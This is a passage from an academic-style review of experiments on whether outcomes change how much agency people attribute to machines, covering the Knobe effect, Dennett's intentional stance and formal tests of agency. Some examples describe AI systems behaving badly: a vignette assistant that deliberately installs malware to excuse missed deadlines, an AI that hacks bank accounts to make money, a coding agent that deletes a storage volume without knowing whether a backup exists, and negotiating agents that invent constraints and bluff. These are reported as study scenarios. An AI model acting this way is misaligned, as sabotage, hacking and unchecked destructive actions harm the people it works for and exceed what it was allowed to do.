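In Gerstenberg and colleagues' model, an observer considers three types of player. An average player follows the odds, a skilled player can predict what will happen this time, and an unskilled player misreads the signs. Some goalkeepers can probably read a striker, so the save suggests skill, but hardly anyone can predict a spinner, so the winning bet suggests a poor choice and good luck. The model closely matched people's judgments of responsibility in three experiments. The experiments were about human players, but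 by the same reasoning, a win at chess would be good evidence that a machine can plan, while a win at roulette would be almost no evidence.

### When the manner of failure is informative

Robots can fail at the same task in ways that reveal different things about them. In one task that van der Woerdt and Haselager showed participants on video, a small humanoid robot has to put a toy giraffe in a box. It fails in both versions of the video. In one, the giraffe slips from its hands on the way, and in the other, the robot grasps the giraffe properly and then throws it away.

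The researchers expected people to judge the two failures differently, based on psychologist Bernard Weiner's theory of how people judge one another. Observers attribute a student's failure on a test to a lack of ability if the student tried hard, and to a lack of effort if the student went to parties instead of studying. Only the lack of effort implies agency, because the student could control effort but not ability.

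Sixty-three people each watched seven videos of robots. Thirty-one saw only robots that seemed to lack ability, and the other 32 saw only robots that seemed to lack effort. After each video, participants answered five questions about the robot's control over the situation and its ability to make its own decisions. The average agency rating, from 1 to 5, was 2.12 for lack of ability and 2.80 for lack of effort (p < 0.001). Blame was also higher for lack of effort (2.04 versus 1.55), as was disappointment (1.53 versus 1.18), but participants were not significantly angrier or more eager to put the robot away.

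Bayes' rule explains why this difference is reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that robots able to make decisions and robots unable to make them both drop a toy 20% of the time. A drop is then no evidence about which kind of robot it is. But suppose that robots able to make decisions throw the toy away 5% of the time, and the others do so 1% of the time. If the prior probability that the robot can make decisions is 0.5, a throw raises it to 0.83. Describing both events only as failures leaves out the information that distinguishes them.

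Participants also found the robots less predictable when the robots seemed not to be trying. When van der Woerdt and Haselager adjusted for predictability, the effect on agency became much smaller, though it remained significant (p = 0.038). They treat predictability as a possible rival explanation, but on the Bayesian account it is partly the same explanation, because a throw is evidence of agency precisely when a simple mechanism would be unlikely to produce it. Adjusting for predictability may therefore remove some of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

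The ratings differed, but it is less clear what they measured. Agency ratings correlated at 0.85 with ratings of experience, which covered beliefs, goals and desires as well as emotions, so participants may have been reporting one general impression of how much of a mind the robot had. The researchers also did not check whether participants saw the throw as a lack of effort, and some may have thought the robot was playful or stubborn. Even the higher average rating was below the middle of the scale.

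The experiment does not measure $\Delta$ because the robots moved differently. To measure it, the experiment could use two videos in which the robot throws the giraffe in exactly the same way, but the giraffe bounces into the box in one and off the rim in the other. Any difference in agency ratings would then have to come from the result.

### Identical advice and different results

In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) predict that people who get better results will think better of an adviser, even if its advice was identical. In their example, two equally able students use the same AI tool to find papers for a literature review. It gives both the same advice, some of it wrong. By luck, one student follows only the good advice and gets a higher grade.

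They tested the prediction with data from two earlier experiments. In both, participants searched a series of locations with a simulated robot. The robot entered each location first and recommended whether to put on protective gear. The gear always protected participants, but those who entered a dangerous location without it died in the game. The researchers had scripted the robot's sensor readings and recommendations, so participants with the same version of the robot got different results only because they made different choices.

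The first experiment had 199 participants, who completed three missions of eight locations each, and the second had 159, who completed one mission of 45 locations. Afterwards, participants in both experiments rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 7. Gurney and colleagues used regression to test whether the share of correct choices predicted these ratings, adjusting for the version of the robot and how often the participant had followed its advice.

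| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +0.30 | +0.45 |
| Ability | +0.01 (not significant; 78 people) | +0.30 |
| Integrity | +0.19 | −0.07 (not significant) |

The table shows the predicted change in each rating when the share of correct choices rises by ten percentage points. Benevolence, which included the robot's concern for the participant's welfare, was the only trait significantly associated with that share in both experiments. The result for ability in the second experiment is weaker than it looks, because adding the participants' choices did not significantly improve the model as a whole (p = 0.079).

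Gurney and colleagues conclude that people let irrelevant information, such as how they felt about the mission, affect their ratings. That may be right, but the researchers did not randomly assign participants to good or bad results. Among people who followed the robot equally often, those with more correct choices were better at telling its good advice from its bad advice. They may have paid more attention or understood its explanations better, and so thought more highly of it.

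In the second experiment, among people with the same share of correct choices, those who followed the robot ten percentage points more often rated its benevolence about 0.52 points lower. This slightly more than cancels the 0.45 points in the table, so the model predicts no gain in benevolence for someone who did better by following the robot more. The study is therefore suggestive evidence that results affect people's opinions of an adviser. Participants also rated traits related to trust and were not asked whether the robot could plan or choose.

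*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 2,505 people solved a puzzle with other players. An AI manager then appeared to choose the best player for a £0.50 bonus, but the choice was random. Players who won the bonus rated the manager as fairer, more competent and more trustworthy, and winning or losing affected every rating more than the manager's described competence or gender did.

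This shows that the award caused the difference, but not that the players made a mistake. Only the experimenters knew that the choice was random, so the players had reason to treat it as evidence of the manager's judgment. About a third of players won. Suppose a player thinks there is a 50% chance that they were the best of three, and a 50% chance that the manager always picks the best player rather than picking at random. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the manager always picks the best player should rise to 60% if the player wins and fall to 43% if they lose.

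### When a shift is an error

Baron and Hershey describe two legitimate uses of an outcome. It can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew, and it can help people estimate the odds in a series of similar cases, as drawing cards helps them learn what is in an unfamiliar deck. People learn whether a system is reliable in this second way. Neither use applies to judging a single decision if the judge already knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew.

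People still use the outcome in such cases. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a version of the bypass case in which the stated risk of death was 8% when the operation succeeded and 2% when the patient died. The decision to operate was therefore better in the version that ended in death, but respondents rated it lower, which no reasonable use of the stated odds can explain. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the decision at 0.88 when the patient died and 1.66 when the operation succeeded.

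For perceived agency, a difference between two outcomes is clearly an error when all of these conditions hold:

- People know what the machine did and what information it had, so they don't need to infer either from the result.
- They believe what the experimenter has told them, including any claim that the result was luck.
- Given the machine's behaviour and information, the result was equally likely whether or not the machine can plan, choose and control itself.
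- The question is about that capacity, and not about how good the decision was or how much punishment it deserves.

In symbols, the third condition is

$$P(\text{result}\mid\text{behaviour, information, agent})=P(\text{result}\mid\text{behaviour, information, device}).$$

If the two sides differ, some shift is justified, but people can still shift too far. In the hidden opponent example, someone who goes from 0.5 to 0.9 after one loss has overreacted, because the loss supports only 0.62. To detect such an error, a researcher needs to know each person's prior and how often they think an agent would cause a loss. Two people with different priors can reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

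Researchers can study the shift without settling this question. Hershey and Baron criticized other research for failing to show that judging by outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz (1995) replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* that the behaviour is worth studying either way. But anyone who wants to correct people's judgments needs to know whether those judgments are wrong.

By these standards, the treasure hunt could not have shown that students were making an error, even if losing had changed how they saw the app. They believed their rankings were real, so coming 68th was some evidence about how well the app worked. The fertilizer story is a better test, because readers knew both that rain had decided the outcome and whether the robot had known about the pollution. If readers really thought the robot had known less because people nearby fell ill, they were mistaken.

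## Why the experiments disagree

Players saw a robot that cheated them as more of an agent, while people who watched a robot kick an old man attributed less agency to it. Students who lost a treasure hunt rated their app about the same as students who won. These results conflict only if the experiments measured the same thing. To some extent, the researchers asked different questions, compared different events and used machines that people see differently, but the questions and events explain more of the disagreement than the machines do.

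### The side-effect effect

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company's chairman. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, which harms the environment. A second version replaces "harm" with "help" throughout.

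Of those who read the first version, 82% said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, and of those who read the second, 77% said that he had not helped it intentionally. This pattern is called the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect. Knobe found it again when he asked another 42 people about a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill, and whose order moves his soldiers either into the line of fire or out of it.

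The effect holds in a large sample. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the chairman story to 2,295 people from a random sample of German households. In the harm version, 90.5% called the side effect intentional, compared with about 7.5% in the help version. The gap was about 20 percentage points smaller among first-generation immigrants and about 11 points larger among managers, but it did not vary with personality.

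Readers of both versions assume that the chairman can plan and choose, so judgments of whether he acted intentionally can differ by 83 percentage points between versions with no difference in perceived agency. Similarly, if people said that a coding agent deleted data intentionally when the loss was permanent, but not when a backup saved the firm, that alone would not show that they thought the agent was better at planning in the first case.

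The chairman story also differs from the two-firm example in what the decision-maker knows. The chairman hears about the side effect from the vice-president before deciding. In the harm version he goes ahead despite a reason not to, and in the help version he ignores an extra reason to do what he already wanted to do. The coding agent doesn't know about the backup at either firm, so it doesn't ignore anything at one firm that it considers at the other.

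This difference matters more on some explanations of the effect than on others. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes work by the psychologists Uttich and Lombrozo, who argue that people respond to the breaking of a norm, moral or not. If they are right, there should be no effect when the two cases differ only in luck, because the machine has broken the same norms in both. Knobe suggested a different explanation. His participants blamed the decision-maker heavily for harm (4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6) but gave little praise for help (1.4), and he proposed that this asymmetry may explain the asymmetry in intentionality. If blame does affect what people say about intentions, anything that increases blame, including bad luck, could affect it too.

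The German data are consistent with a link between blame and judgments of intentionality, but they can't show which influences the other. People who called the harm intentional assigned more blame than those who didn't (5.3 against 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 6). However, when Schmidt-Petri and colleagues compared people who had given the same answer about intention, the overall gap of 2.7 points between blame and praise only halved. Much of that gap therefore doesn't depend on whether people think the chairman meant the outcome.

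### Judgments of robots that behave badly

Bad behaviour can also make people more willing to describe a robot as acting on purpose. In *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, Maier, Leonhardt and colleagues (2025) taught 30 people short stories about 18 human-like robots. One robot reports children to the secret police, another assembles warehouse orders, and a third teaches social skills to people with autism. Participants then rated each robot's behaviour from −50 (mechanistic) to 50 (intentional), which is close to rating whether the robot is a tool or an agent.

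Robots with bad stories scored about 10 points higher than robots with neutral ones, while good stories made no significant difference. The comparison with neutral stories indicates that the bad stories raised the ratings, rather than the good stories lowering them. Brain recordings also differed between bad and neutral stories within 180 milliseconds of a robot's face appearing, which suggests that the stories affected how people perceived the faces as well as the answers they gave. But the robots did quite different jobs, so the stories differed in the robots' behaviour as well as its effects.

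Swiderska and Küster's study of care robots seems to have produced a different result mainly because of the choice of question, since the robot that kicked the man seemed more intentional but less of an agent. In their experiment with still images, they also asked how active the robot seemed, using words such as "vigorous" and "willful". The robot attacking with a bat scored 4.87 out of 7 for activity, compared with 4.13 for the one reaching out to help and 4.05 for the one doing nothing, although the three robots' agency ratings did not clearly differ.

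Even when researchers ask about "moral agency", they can get two answers. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis report two experiments, with 720 and 684 Americans. Both described an assistant at an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately installs malicious software on company equipment so it can use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Its coworkers can't do their jobs properly, and many get scolded. In the other, it follows standard procedure to install specialized software, and work goes on as usual.

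Participants rated how likely the assistant was to act badly (for example, doing something illegal after being told not to) and how likely it was to act well (for example, taking a risk to save someone in danger). The researchers call these negative and positive moral agency. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, first after ordinary work and then after sabotage. In the second experiment, the assistant's name was Ezal.

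| What people rated | Negative moral agency | Positive moral agency |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot assistant | 2.63 → 4.53 | 4.45 → 3.58 |
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 → 3.93 | 5.05 → 4.08 |
| Ezal, an AI assistant | 2.38 → 5.17 | 4.71 → 3.16 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 → 3.61 | 4.95 → 4.73 |

The same sabotage raised ratings of moral agency for bad deeds and lowered them for good deeds. A researcher who asked about only one kind of deed would therefore conclude that wrongdoing makes an AI seem either more or less of a moral agent, depending on the kind. Averaging the two ratings for the chatbot gives a rise of about half a point, but that average is hard to interpret.

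Both ratings are predictions about conduct, not measures of perceived agency. People could sensibly expect that an assistant that has sabotaged its coworkers might do something similar again, even if they regard it as a badly designed tool. Even a question about planning would have measured a response to the assistant's behaviour, because only one version of the story describes the assistant as having a devious scheme.

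The effect on AIs in general is more surprising, since the other AIs had done nothing. When Ezal was human, the sabotage did not significantly change ratings of humans in general (4.05 and 4.15 for negative moral agency). Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are. In the first experiment, ratings of human assistants in general also worsened after one of them misbehaved, so there was no such double standard. The report of that experiment mistakenly states that negative moral agency rose more for the individual chatbot than for the individual human, although the averages show a larger rise for the human (2.6 points, against 1.9 for the chatbot).

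This spread from one AI to others is a problem for experiments in which each person judges several machines. If someone reads about a coding agent that wipes a database and then about another that does well, the first story could affect the rating of the second agent. Having each person judge one machine with one outcome is safer.

### Human-like robots and plain machines

If people apply the same habits to machines as to one another, the effects should be strongest for machines that resemble people. *You Did That on Purpose!* (Kegel and Ghanem, 2024) tested this with good and bad side effects of decisions made by a human, an android (a robot made to look like a real person) or a humanoid robot (one with a human shape that is still clearly a machine). They found the side-effect effect for the human and the android, but not for the humanoid. None of the explanations they tested could account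 for the effect in the android.

The result suggests that appearance matters, though finding an effect for one robot but not another doesn't by itself show that the two differ. It also fits poorly with the study by Maier and colleagues, whose robots were humanoid and still seemed more intentional when their stories were negative. That could be because reporting children to the police is a robot's main job and not a side effect. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi note that people often explain robots' mistakes as deliberate choices. They say nobody yet knows whether this depends on how human the robot looks, but they predict that it does.

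What a machine is called can affect how people judge it, even if they never see it. For *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) wrote 24 short stories about accidents, each with two versions that differed only in whether the text said "autonomous robot" or "machine". In one story, a worker repairing a conveyor belt at a car plant is impaled in the shoulder by a metal rod that the robot or machine is moving. Each participant read eight stories, four with each wording, and rated agency and blame from 1 to 7.

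In the first study, with 145 people, the robot label raised the agency people attributed by 0.27 points and blame by 0.29. In the second, with 143 people, it raised them by 0.30 and 0.35. The label did not change how much people blamed the manager responsible for safety, whom they rated only in the first study. People attributed almost no capacity for experience to either robots or machines, so evidently they could blame a machine without thinking it could feel.

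A third study, with 282 people, described a military robot with either more or less sophisticated sensors, navigation and ability to recognize people. This time the difference in agency ratings was much larger, at 4.24 against 3.15, and about the same as the difference between kicking and helping in the care robot animations. How a story describes a machine can therefore change agency ratings as much as extreme misbehaviour does, so comparing ratings across experiments is risky.

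But differences between machines can't explain why the direction of the effect changes. Humanoid robots seemed more intentional when they cheated at Battleship or informed on children, and less agentic when they kicked an old man. In the animations, the contrast between intentionality and agency appeared in ratings of a single robot. The type of machine probably affects how large the effect is, and sometimes whether there is one.

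### Whether blame can raise perceived agency

Dawtry and Callan conclude that people blame robots more because they see more agency in them. In their analysis, perceived agency accounts for about half of the robot label's effect on blame. They did not test whether people see more agency in robots because they blame them more. They considered this unlikely because earlier research found that perceived mental states affect blame, not the reverse. They also saw no reason why people would blame a robot more than a machine for an identical accident unless people already thought the robot had something the machine lacked.

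The second argument is good for the comparison between robots and machines, but it doesn't address the comparison between good and bad outcomes, where people have an obvious reason to assign more blame after harm. If blame raises perceived agency, harm will raise perceived agency too. But if perceived agency affects blame and not the reverse, a bad outcome can increase blame without making the machine look more like an agent.

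A simple model makes the difference exact. Let $A$ be perceived agency and $B$ blame, and let $H$ be 1 if harm follows and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that

$$B = c + \kappa H + \delta A, \qquad A = a + \beta B.$$

Here $\kappa$ is how much harm directly increases blame, $\delta$ is how much each point of agency adds to blame, and $\beta$ is how much each point of blame adds to agency. The constants $a$ and $c$ cover everything else, including the machine's label. Subtracting the equations for no harm from those for harm gives

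$$\Delta = \beta(\kappa + \delta\Delta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta = \frac{\beta\kappa}{1-\beta\delta}.$$

If $\beta$ is zero, then $\Delta$ is zero, however strongly harm affects blame. If $\beta$ is 0.2, $\delta$ is 0.5 and harm directly adds two points of blame, then $\Delta$ is about 0.44 points. The model leaves out other ways a result might affect perceived agency, such as surprise.

The first two studies can't provide that number because every story ended in an injury, so $H$ was always 1. Dawtry and Callan estimated $\delta$ at 0.57 in one study and 0.54 in the other, but if blame also raises attributed agency, that effect accounts for part of the association.

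In the third study, participants rated the military robot's agency before they learned that a girl had died after it fired its machine gun, so blame for her death could not have affected the rating. They still blamed the more sophisticated robot more than the less sophisticated one (3.53 against 2.95). This is good evidence that perceived agency increases blame, but it does not show whether blame can also increase perceived agency, as Knobe suggested for intentionality.

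The link between agency and blame can even be negative. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, by Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, reports a game in which people who saw more agency in the robot held it less responsible relative to themselves (a correlation of −0.43). In Dawtry and Callan's stories, the corresponding correlation for robots was positive, at about 0.4, and it was clear which machine had caused the injury. In the game, either player's choices could have been at fault, and people may have thought a partner who seemed intelligent was less likely to have made the mistake.

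Kawai and colleagues also measured agency before and after the game, which few others have done. They had told players to expect about 500 yen, and everyone earned less. Ratings of agency did not change significantly for the human, the robot or the computer. But the study had no group that did well, the losses were small, and people who have just filled in a questionnaire may try to give consistent answers the second time.

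### What the experiments compared

Many studies that seem to be about failure don't compare it with success. In the first study of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, 50 people read about an AI system that was told only to make money and chose to hack bank accounts. They rated the AI higher than its user as a cause of the losses (80 against 42 out of 100) and thought it better able to foresee them (68 against 38). But nobody read about the same system making money honestly, and people might have rated it just as high in that case.

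The table lists the main experiments with machines, beginning with those that changed what the machine did.

| Study | What varied | What people judged | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlin and Baron | Claw shut a box or opened it | Whether the claw had a goal, inferred from looking times | 40 infants | Goal only after shutting |
| Ullman and colleagues | Robot cheated or played honestly | Intentionality | 92 saw the robot | Higher after cheating |
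| Yasuda and colleagues | Robot cheated, swore, insulted or stretched | Described as an agent | 80 | Higher for cheating than stretching |
| Maier and colleagues | Robot's story was bad, neutral or good | Intentional or mechanistic | 30 | Higher for bad than neutral |
| Swiderska and Küster, animations | Robot or human kicked a man or ran to help | Planning, self-control and five other capacities | 129 | Lower after the kick |
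| Manoli and colleagues | Assistant sabotaged work or did its job | Likely to act badly; likely to act well | 720 and 684 | First higher, second lower |
| van der Woerdt and Haselager | Robot failed from lack of effort or ability | Control and decision-making | 63 | Higher for lack of effort |
| Stuart and Kneer | Drought or rain | Knowledge; blame | 181 read about the robot | Knowledge unclear, blame lower after harm |
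| Jia and colleagues | Random ranking, first or 68th | Whether the app acted deliberately | 31 | No significant difference |
| Longin and colleagues | Crash or no crash | Whether the system was a tool | 746 | No significant difference |
| Kawai and colleagues | Before or after a poor result | Agency | 48 | No significant change |
| Dawtry and Callan, first two studies | "Robot" or "machine" in an accident | Agency; blame | 145 and 143 | Both higher for robots |

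The experiments that found a clear rise or fall in something close to agency all changed the machine's behaviour or its description. Those that changed only the result found no clear change in answers to the question closest to agency. Most of the disagreement is therefore between experiments that don't measure $\Delta$. The main exception is Morewedge's gambles, but they involved a hidden person, not a machine.

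The treasure hunt, the fertilizer story and the crash study are weak evidence that outcomes have no effect on perceived agency, because none of them measured how well people thought the machine could plan or control itself.

### An experiment that could decide between the views

The fertilizer experiment is the best starting point because its outcome depended on the weather. A version with the coding agent could also make the outcome depend on an outside event, and add the missing questions. All participants would read that the agent, not knowing whether a copy exists, deletes a storage volume to clear a login error. Some would learn that the hosting company happened to have made a backup that night, so the firm recovered everything within the hour. Others would learn that a power cut had stopped the backup and the records were permanently lost. A third group would not learn the outcome.

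The experiment should also vary the reader's role and knowledge. Half of the readers would play the firm's engineer, and half would play a customer. Within each half, some would see a full log of what the agent did and what information it had, and the rest would see only a short summary. The four views then predict different signs for $\Delta$.

| View | Engineer | Customer | Effect of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
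| Failure raises perceived agency | Positive | Positive | Some shift remains |
| Harm lowers perceived agency | Negative | Negative | Some shift remains |
| People assign agency where they want credit or blame to fall | Positive | Negative | The two still differ |
| Outcomes are fair evidence | Same sign as the customer | Same sign as the engineer | Shift falls to about zero |

The log does not perfectly separate the first view from the fourth. If people see minds in machines because they want to understand the machines, a log that explains the agent's behaviour should weaken that wish and shrink the shift. The readers who never learn the result could estimate how often a program that plans, and one that doesn't, would cause a permanent loss. A shift larger than those estimates justify would count against the fourth view.

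*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) notes that some researchers have found that planning and self-control belong to different dimensions of mind, so the two need separate scores. The experiment should also ask about intentionality, blame and credit, but only after the agency questions, so that people don't adjust their agency ratings to fit the blame they have just assigned.

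To test whether blame itself raises perceived agency, researchers could tell another group that the records were lost and that the hosting company had accepted full liability for the missing backup. This should reduce blame for the agent without changing anything it did. If $\beta$ is above zero, participants should also rate the agent lower on planning or self-control.

A laboratory version could give people a real stake by letting them choose a coding agent for a paid task, then randomly determine whether the agent's work survives. Another could compare success with failure by varying whether a server fault stops the command from clearing the login error.

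Three outcomes, two roles and two levels of information make twelve groups. Suppose the aim is an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the engineers' shift and the customers' shift, averaged over the two levels of information. The number of people needed in each group is then

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{0.2}\right)^2 = 392,$$

or about 4,700 in total. That is roughly twice the size of the German survey, and the researchers would need to recruit more to allow for exclusions. Manoli and colleagues excluded between 16% and 21% of their recruits, many of whom had failed a check on whether the assistant was a human or an AI.

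A sample of this size would be large enough to estimate the shift for each role to within about 0.1 standard deviations. If both estimates were close to zero, either the first three views would be wrong about this kind of machine, or the effects they predict would be too small to explain why one person calls it an agent and another calls it a tool.

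## Whether any test of agency is independent of outcomes

An experiment can show that perceived agency changes with the outcome. To say that people are mistaken, a researcher also needs a way to judge how much agency the system has that doesn't depend on the outcome. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests. Some treat agency as a way of explaining a system, and count the system as an agent if the explanation works. Others treat agency as a feature of how the system works, which an experimenter could discover.

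A test of agency might give different verdicts on the same machine depending on luck, for example if its verdict on the coding agent changed because one firm had a backup. A test that ignores luck can still depend on the machine's competence, meaning how well it usually does, or on the purposes of the person applying the test.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In a 1971 paper, Dennett described three ways to predict a chess-playing computer's next move. The physical stance means using the machine's physical state and the laws of nature to trace energy through the circuits until a move comes out. The design stance means working from knowledge of the program and assuming that the machine runs as its designers intended. The intentional stance means predicting the move a sensible player would make in the computer's position. It requires no knowledge of circuits or code, but it assumes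 that nothing has broken and that the program plays rationally.

Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* explains that, for Dennett, something counts as an intentional system if treating it as though it had beliefs and desires makes its behaviour predictable. It doesn't matter whether a chess computer really wants to win. Dennett added that something is an intentional system only in relation to somebody who is trying to explain or predict its behaviour. The computer may be one for its opponent, but not for the engineer who repairs it and thinks only about the wiring.

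According to Coyne's *Intentional systems* (2023), Dennett thought that people most often take the physical stance when something isn't working as it should. For example, the water is enough to explain why a wet match won't light. If a faulty memory chip makes a chess computer play nonsense, an opponent who keeps looking for the sensible move will predict badly and would do better to learn about the chip. If the cause is a bug, a programmer can return to the design stance and predict the nonsense from the code. In both cases, the failure is a good reason to stop treating the computer as an agent.

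People whose computers often malfunctioned saw more of a mind in them. By Dennett's test, they were right only if this helped them predict what the computer would do, and it probably didn't. Someone who thinks their laptop is malicious still can't predict when it will next crash, whereas a technician who finds a failing disk has a reasonable idea.

A bad result does not always mean that something has broken. A chess program that loses to a stronger one is still easiest to predict by assuming that it looks for good moves. At both firms in the database example, an observer could have predicted the command by assuming that the coding agent wanted to clear the login error and believed that deleting the data would do it. The observer would have made this prediction without knowing about the backup, so luck can't affect whether the agent passes this test. The agent's competence does matter, because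 no goal would help anyone predict commands that had nothing to do with its task.

Dennett allowed that people can take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett describes a thermostat this way. At noon, it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted the room to be at 65, and thought that closing a switch would warm it. This description predicts correctly, but so does a description of the switch. Bennett therefore adds a "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different things that it senses. The goal of finding food shows what these cases have in common, which a physiological account is unlikely to do. A simple thermostat has only one way to warm a room, so attributing beliefs and desires to it doesn't reveal any common pattern that a description of the switch would miss.

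### Putting obstacles in an agent's way

Bennett's condition suggests testing coding agents by blocking one route to a goal and seeing whether the agent finds another. Gervais and Nay did something close to this in *The Phantom Agent*. They asked an AI agent to build a working server with a login system and introduced failures while it worked. Software it needed was missing, it lacked permission to use certain files, other programs were using the network ports, and its settings became corrupted partway through. They randomly varied the order and severity of these failures over 50 trials.

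The agent did not switch goals in any trial, even when it gave up. It almost never just repeated a failed command, but tried another method and sometimes another programming language. Trials with all four kinds of failure had the highest completion rate. Gervais and Nay think this was because the agent dropped an approach that could not work instead of trying to patch it. They do not give the completion rates or the number of trials at each level of severity, so the pattern could be chance.

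Gervais and Nay classified several failed trials as "gave up" even though the agent had written complete code that met every substantive requirement. The code could not run because of faults the researchers had introduced. Anyone who counted only working servers would think the agent had been less capable in these trials, when the difference may have come from those faults.

The experiment is good evidence that the agent could pursue one goal in several ways, which a thermostat can't do. It is weaker evidence that the agent kept the goal by itself, since the original instruction probably stayed in its context throughout. It would be useful to compare the agent with a simple script that tries the next alternative on a list whenever a command fails. The evaluation also needs an independent check, because Claude Code, an AI coding tool, designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary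 evaluation with little human steering.

In a second experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions, one trying to minimize the cost and the other to maximize revenue. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. A buyer's bluff about its budget is easy to understand as an attempt to get a lower price, so the intentional stance works well here. But every session ended in agreement, so the experiment can't show whether the agents would have behaved differently in a failing negotiation.

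### Turning the intentional stance into a calculation

Orseau and colleagues used a formal version of the intentional stance to compare goal-based and mechanical descriptions of a system. They tested it on a triangle moving around a grid. In the agent model, the triangle usually made one of the best moves for reaching one of four balloons but sometimes made a mistake, at an unknown rate. In the device model, each move depended only on the previous move and what was directly ahead.

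For a simplified example, suppose that there is only one possible goal and the system makes ten moves. Each time it has four options, of which exactly one is best. If $k$ of the ten moves are best, the agent model gives the whole sequence a probability of

$$\frac{1}{11\binom{10}{k}}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{10-k}.$$

Suppose the only alternative to an agent is a device that moves at random, which gives every sequence of ten moves a probability of $(1/4)^{10}$. If both models are equally likely at the start, the system is almost certainly an agent when all ten moves are best. The probability that it is an agent falls to 0.61 when five are best, and to 0.38 when four are. Whether the system finally reaches the goal makes no difference to these probabilities.

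The method can still identify an agent when it moves inefficiently. In one test, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the calculation favored an agent by about 98,000 to 1. The method classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, because a simple rule about turning at walls explained its moves better than any of the four goals. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, neither model explained its moves well, and the probability that it was a device was 0.92.

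Whether an observer calls something an agent also depends on what the observer assumes about agents. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to a different one. Given the same moves, an observer who assumed that agents never change their goals would have called the triangle a device, while one who allowed for occasional changes would have called it an agent. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe as an agent or as a device, so even a slight leaning towards one kind of explanation could decide which description an observer chooses.

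*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) interprets the method as Dennett might, holding that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is an agent and that the description only fits the system better or worse. The paper also notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds, which are far simpler than the servers on which a coding agent works.

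### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this method considers only what a system actually does. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't meet this definition, because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider. Someone who looked only at the result, however, might conclude that the rock was trying to stop the water.

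Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it goes the way it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.70,$$

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. The experimenter then changes $q$ to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn about the change over many trials. The two probabilities swap, so a mouse that is after the cheese will start choosing left.

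Further changes to the setup show why the mouse adapts. First, the experimenter stops the mouse's choice from affecting where it ends up. If the mouse still responds to the location of the cheese, the consequences of its choice can't be the reason. Next, the experimenter restores that link but makes getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. By making such changes systematically, the experimenter can work out which variables are decisions, goals or neither. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under certain assumptions.

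Even a mouse that always makes the best choice misses the cheese 30% of the time, and this does not count against it. The procedure tests whether the system responds to changes it can learn about before it chooses how to act. The coding agent had no information about a backup at either firm, so whether one existed can't affect the verdict.

A researcher could apply the test by telling the agent in some runs that a backup exists and in others that the deletion will be permanent. If the agent deletes the data only when told there is a backup, keeping the records seems to be one of its goals. If it deletes the data either way, it may still be an agent trying to clear the login error. To check, the researcher could tell it that deleting the data won't clear the error and see whether it tries something else.

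A thermostat fails this test because it would carry on as before if someone altered the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They take the same view of most programs that learn by trial and error during training, because the finished program won't adapt to a new environment unless somebody retrains it. A coding agent built on a language model is a less clear case. Its parameters also stay fixed after training, but it can read that a command now does something different and act accordingly.

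The procedure's result also depends on competence, because the proof assumes that agents always choose the best available option. If a mouse wanted the cheese but never noticed that the cheese had moved, the procedure would classify the mouse the same way as the rock.

### The observer's choices

The test's result also depends on the observer, because the researcher chooses which variables to include. If the researcher leaves out the cheese, for example, the procedure will identify the mouse's position as its goal.

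In their 2004 account of agency, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders judge a system at a "level of abstraction", meaning a chosen set of features to observe. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) lists their three criteria as interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Roughly, the system and its surroundings must affect each other, the system must be able to change its state without an immediate outside cause, and its experience must be able to change the rules by which it acts.

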